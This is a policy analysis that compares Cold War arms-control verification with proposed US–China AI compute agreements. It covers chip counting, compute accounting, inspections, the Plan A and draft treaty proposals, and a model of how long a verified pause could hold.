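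A counting rule like those in SALT II could reduce the need for access. The agreement could assume that every declared data centre held as many of the newest chips as its power supply could run, unless the owner let inspectors count the real ones. Owners could then keep their chips secret or admit inspectors and use less of their country's quota. But the rule would overstate the compute of any country with less efficient chips. In the earlier example of a 100-megawatt site, it would count a building full of older chips at almost 1.7 times its real capacity.

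### Limiting training runs

A limit on training runs most directly addresses the main concern, the creation of more dangerous models, but it is the hardest of these commitments to check from outside. A satellite can show that a data centre is using power, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The owner records what its chips did, and inspectors verify enough of the record for the owner to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 chips, for example, has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the average speed implied by DeepSeek's figures for V3, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 820,000 chip-hours, or 11 per cent of the month. To rule out such a run, the owner would have to account for at least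 89 per cent of its chips' time. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the whole site for more than 11 months, so a higher limit would be much easier to check at any one site.

The records could reveal customers' questions and documents, or what a military user was working on. Inspectors could verify a training run by repeating part of it, but they would need its code, its data and some version of the weights. They would also have to do this on computers that both governments trusted not to leak anything, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

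Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think a determined government could probably get around the first three until engineers have made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could use them soonest.

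Those methods would probably work better in the United States, where an engineer who reports a violation can turn to a newspaper or a court. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whistleblowers may need protection from their own state. The earliest available evidence would therefore reveal more about the country that is already easier to observe. People in closed states do sometimes report violations, as the Soviet biologist Pasechnik did, but he had to defect, and by then the Soviet Union had been violating the biological weapons ban for more than 14 years.

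### How chips differ from missiles

Limits on missiles did not harm the civilian economy. A cap on chips would restrict banks, hospitals and software companies as well as militaries, so governments would want a higher ceiling and more exceptions. Inspectors would also have to judge what a chip was being used for, whereas simply having an SS-20 after 1991 was a violation.

The Soviet Union could prove that it had destroyed an SS-20 by doing so in front of American inspectors. Deleting an illegally trained model in front of inspectors would not prove that it was gone, because someone may have kept a copy. Inspectors therefore need to discover a forbidden training run before it ends. The late Soviet admission about the Krasnoyarsk radar did less harm because workers could still take the building down.

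Governments owned their missiles, while private companies own most of the chips and employ the people who understand them. Drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, Fujimoto and Benz warn that these companies may give too little weight to national interests.

Compute also grows much faster than missile forces did. SALT I took 30 months to negotiate, and the Soviet ICBM force grew by about half in that time. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold in 30 months. A ceiling that seemed generous when talks opened might be unworkably low by the time the two sides signed.

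### Starting with what both sides can see

The Limited Test Ban Treaty and SALT I succeeded partly because governments could check compliance from outside. Washington and Beijing could likewise begin with an agreement covering what satellites and public records already show, such as the construction of the largest data centres. Such an agreement would expose few secrets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) similarly distinguishes methods a state can use alone from those that need access or special hardware.

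A compute agreement might also limit the wrong thing, as SALT I did when it froze launchers but not warheads. A ceiling on the power used by data centres would encourage companies to install better chips and train models more efficiently. A list of visible data centres would not make any model safer, whereas the test ban at least ended most of the fallout. But the list could serve as a jointly declared baseline for later limits, which SALT I lacked.

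### What American openness is worth

American officials might argue that their country has already disclosed most of its data centres, and that China should give something in return. Chinese officials would have little reason to make concessions for documents they can already download. The United States could threaten to stop publishing them, but the travel closures of 1955 suggest that this would achieve little. Secrecy about power plants and their pollution would also anger Americans who live nearby.

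Washington could still use American openness in a negotiation by promising to maintain it, because China cannot be sure that permits and company filings will stay public. The ABM Treaty protected satellites that the United States and the Soviet Union were already using to monitor each other, and a compute agreement could protect access to public records in the same way.

The United States also has secrets, and it could offer some access to its leading laboratories' weights and training methods in return for a reliable count of Chinese chips. This would be a more equal exchange than Open Skies, because each side would reveal something the other could not easily learn. But the American government would be offering secrets that belong to private companies.

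### Which declaration comes first

A compute agreement could move from less to more sensitive information, as in the American outline of 1955. It could start with national totals, then add locations, the chips at each site, and finally what the chips are used for. This order suits a government hiding targets, but a government hiding weakness would rather declare a few well-known sites and keep the total vague.

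China may want to hide a weakness in compute. It appears to have much less than the United States, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes American export controls and industrial policy as efforts to widen the gap. Washington could use an accurate Chinese total to judge how well the controls were working. It could also judge how far behind China might fall if the talks failed, which would weaken China's bargaining position. This motive is an inference from China's position and from Khrushchev's behaviour during the missile gap.

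Hiding weakness is also risky, because an overestimate of Chinese compute could push American companies and officials to move faster, as overestimates of Soviet missiles did in the early 1960s. The weaker party may also want an agreement more. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote part of the plan it describes, suggests that China would welcome an enforced tie in a race it is losing. China could therefore want the agreement but still resist the declaration needed to start it.

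Exchanging information in stages also lets either side leave once it has learned what it wanted, as the United States could have done after one Open Skies survey. Sealed declarations could reduce this risk. Each government would first hand over a digital fingerprint of every entry on its list, a code that hides the entry but would no longer match if the entry changed. The government would then reveal the entries gradually. This would stop it from secretly changing the list later, but would not prove that the list was complete.

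### One answer and little else

Inspectors at former SS-20 bases used a neutron detector that showed which missile a canister held and little else. Fujimoto and Benz point out that experts could check such a measurement against an objective standard, and that AI has no comparable test for harm before it happens. The lack of such a test is a serious obstacle if inspectors have to decide whether a model is dangerous, but less of one if they only have to establish whether a data centre did the work it declared.

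MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for answering that narrower question. A data centre commits in advance to a record of its chips' work. Inspectors choose entries at random, and isolated computers repeat the work to see whether the results match. If 1 per cent of a large set of records were false, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Each test-ban inspection, by contrast, would have required sending a team to a remote site.

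The equipment is still at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the company is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also says that another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, and a system that works on one rack may not work in a data centre with 100,000 chips. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one type of monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years, but that most methods needed years of research.

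False alarms are another problem. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. It recommends that the parties agree in advance how to disclose more and more until they can tell a fault from cheating. An innocent company with faulty equipment might therefore have to reveal the secrets about its work that the system was designed to protect.

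Some researchers would not wait for the technology. *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, code and records of chip use. Scher and Thiergart also believe that more access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors with such access would probably detect violations well, but they could also learn how a company planned to build its next model. Exposing this kind of collateral information can make an agreement unacceptable.

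### Reciprocal access to American companies

US governments became more cautious about inspections when inspectors might visit American companies, both during the INF talks in 1987 and over the biological weapons protocol in 2001. AI companies have at least as much to protect as those companies did, and the constitutional limits on searches that complicated the INF talks would also apply to data centres.

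Some companies might nevertheless support inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used American chips, it might not need to ban exports to whole countries. Chipmakers would then sell more, while the laboratories would bear most of the risk to weights and training methods. The two groups could lobby against each other.

In 1987 the American government could limit the secrets it exposed to Soviet inspectors by sending them to the plant at Magna, which had stopped making the banned missile's motors. A limit on training would give the government less choice about where inspectors go, because the laboratories with the most valuable secrets are also the ones most likely to do the largest training runs.

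### Two complete plans

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement called Plan A. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty with stricter limits.

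| | Plan A | Draft superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Slower progress, with superintelligence around 2040 | No superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades |
| Training | A ceiling on capability that both countries raise together, then a pause from 2035 to 2040 | No runs above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² |
| Chips | Almost all in licensed data centres that the other country can audit | No more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites |
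| Research | Open to outsiders | Ban on work that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification |

The draft treaty's limits are very low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow. Biden's 2023 reporting threshold was 100 times the treaty's limit. Sixteen H100s running at a third of their peak speed would need about six years to reach that limit, so the treaty could leave such small groups of chips unmonitored with little risk of a forbidden training run.

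Plan A allows for a larger uncertainty. According to Astral Codex Ten, its designers expect the two governments to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In mid-2025, the other 1.5 per cent of the capacity reported by China's industry ministry would have equalled about 12,000 H100s. Running together at a third of their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days, which would be a serious failure under the draft treaty. The designers accept this risk because they calculate that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

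The two plans also treat secrecy differently. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists "total research transparency" among Plan A's principles. Inspectors would have less to steal if companies had already published their methods, much as in the open world Bohr proposed in 1950. But American laboratories would first have to give up an advantage they now protect. The draft treaty keeps more research secret. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would lose its technological lead.

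Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A as "trustless", meaning it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each government would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and the other side's promise not to use inspections for espionage. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist. Khrushchev made the same objection about espionage in 1955, and no instrument in either plan would remove it completely.

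No government backs either plan. The Center for American Progress quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Verification is supposed to solve this problem, but Bessent rejected a pause before anyone had tried to negotiate one.

### How long a pause could last

Gan models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would no longer be learning from the leader's advances. If both stop and the follower secretly resumes, the leader has about 12 months to detect this and respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. If the follower resumed after one year, the leader would have 8.6 months to respond, and if it resumed after two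 years, the leader would have 5.7 months.

In the main example, each country gets 2.5 points from a pause and 1 from an open race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, or 1 if the other side discovers the cheating in time and the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. As the time to respond shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive to keep that chance at 32 per cent. Neither country will accept monitoring that costs more than the 1.5 points it gains by pausing instead of racing. Monitoring costs reach that limit when the time to respond falls to 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause.

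| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Responding takes two months after discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

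Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates do not predict how long a real treaty would last. The model's standard for monitoring is also low, since a cheater facing a 32 per cent chance of discovery would still succeed about two times in three. The American senators who thought seven test-ban inspections a year were too few would probably not have accepted that standard.

In another respect, the model may be too pessimistic about a plan that tracks chips, because it assumes the follower can resume all its research in secret. Under Plan A, a hidden project would have only about 1.5 per cent of the country's chips. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so the project's own research would run at about 12 per cent of normal speed and it would take longer to catch up.

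The model's monitoring cost also leaves out the security cost of transparency, which is central to Coe and Vaynman's theory. If each country also lost 0.5 points because inspectors learned its secrets, it would accept a monitoring cost of at most 1 point. The shortest workable time to respond would then rise from 6.9 to 10.3 months, and the pause could hold only until about month 6. A loss of 0.64 points would prevent the pause from starting. Putting human inspectors inside companies might therefore lower the monitoring cost but still shorten the pause if the inspectors learned too much.
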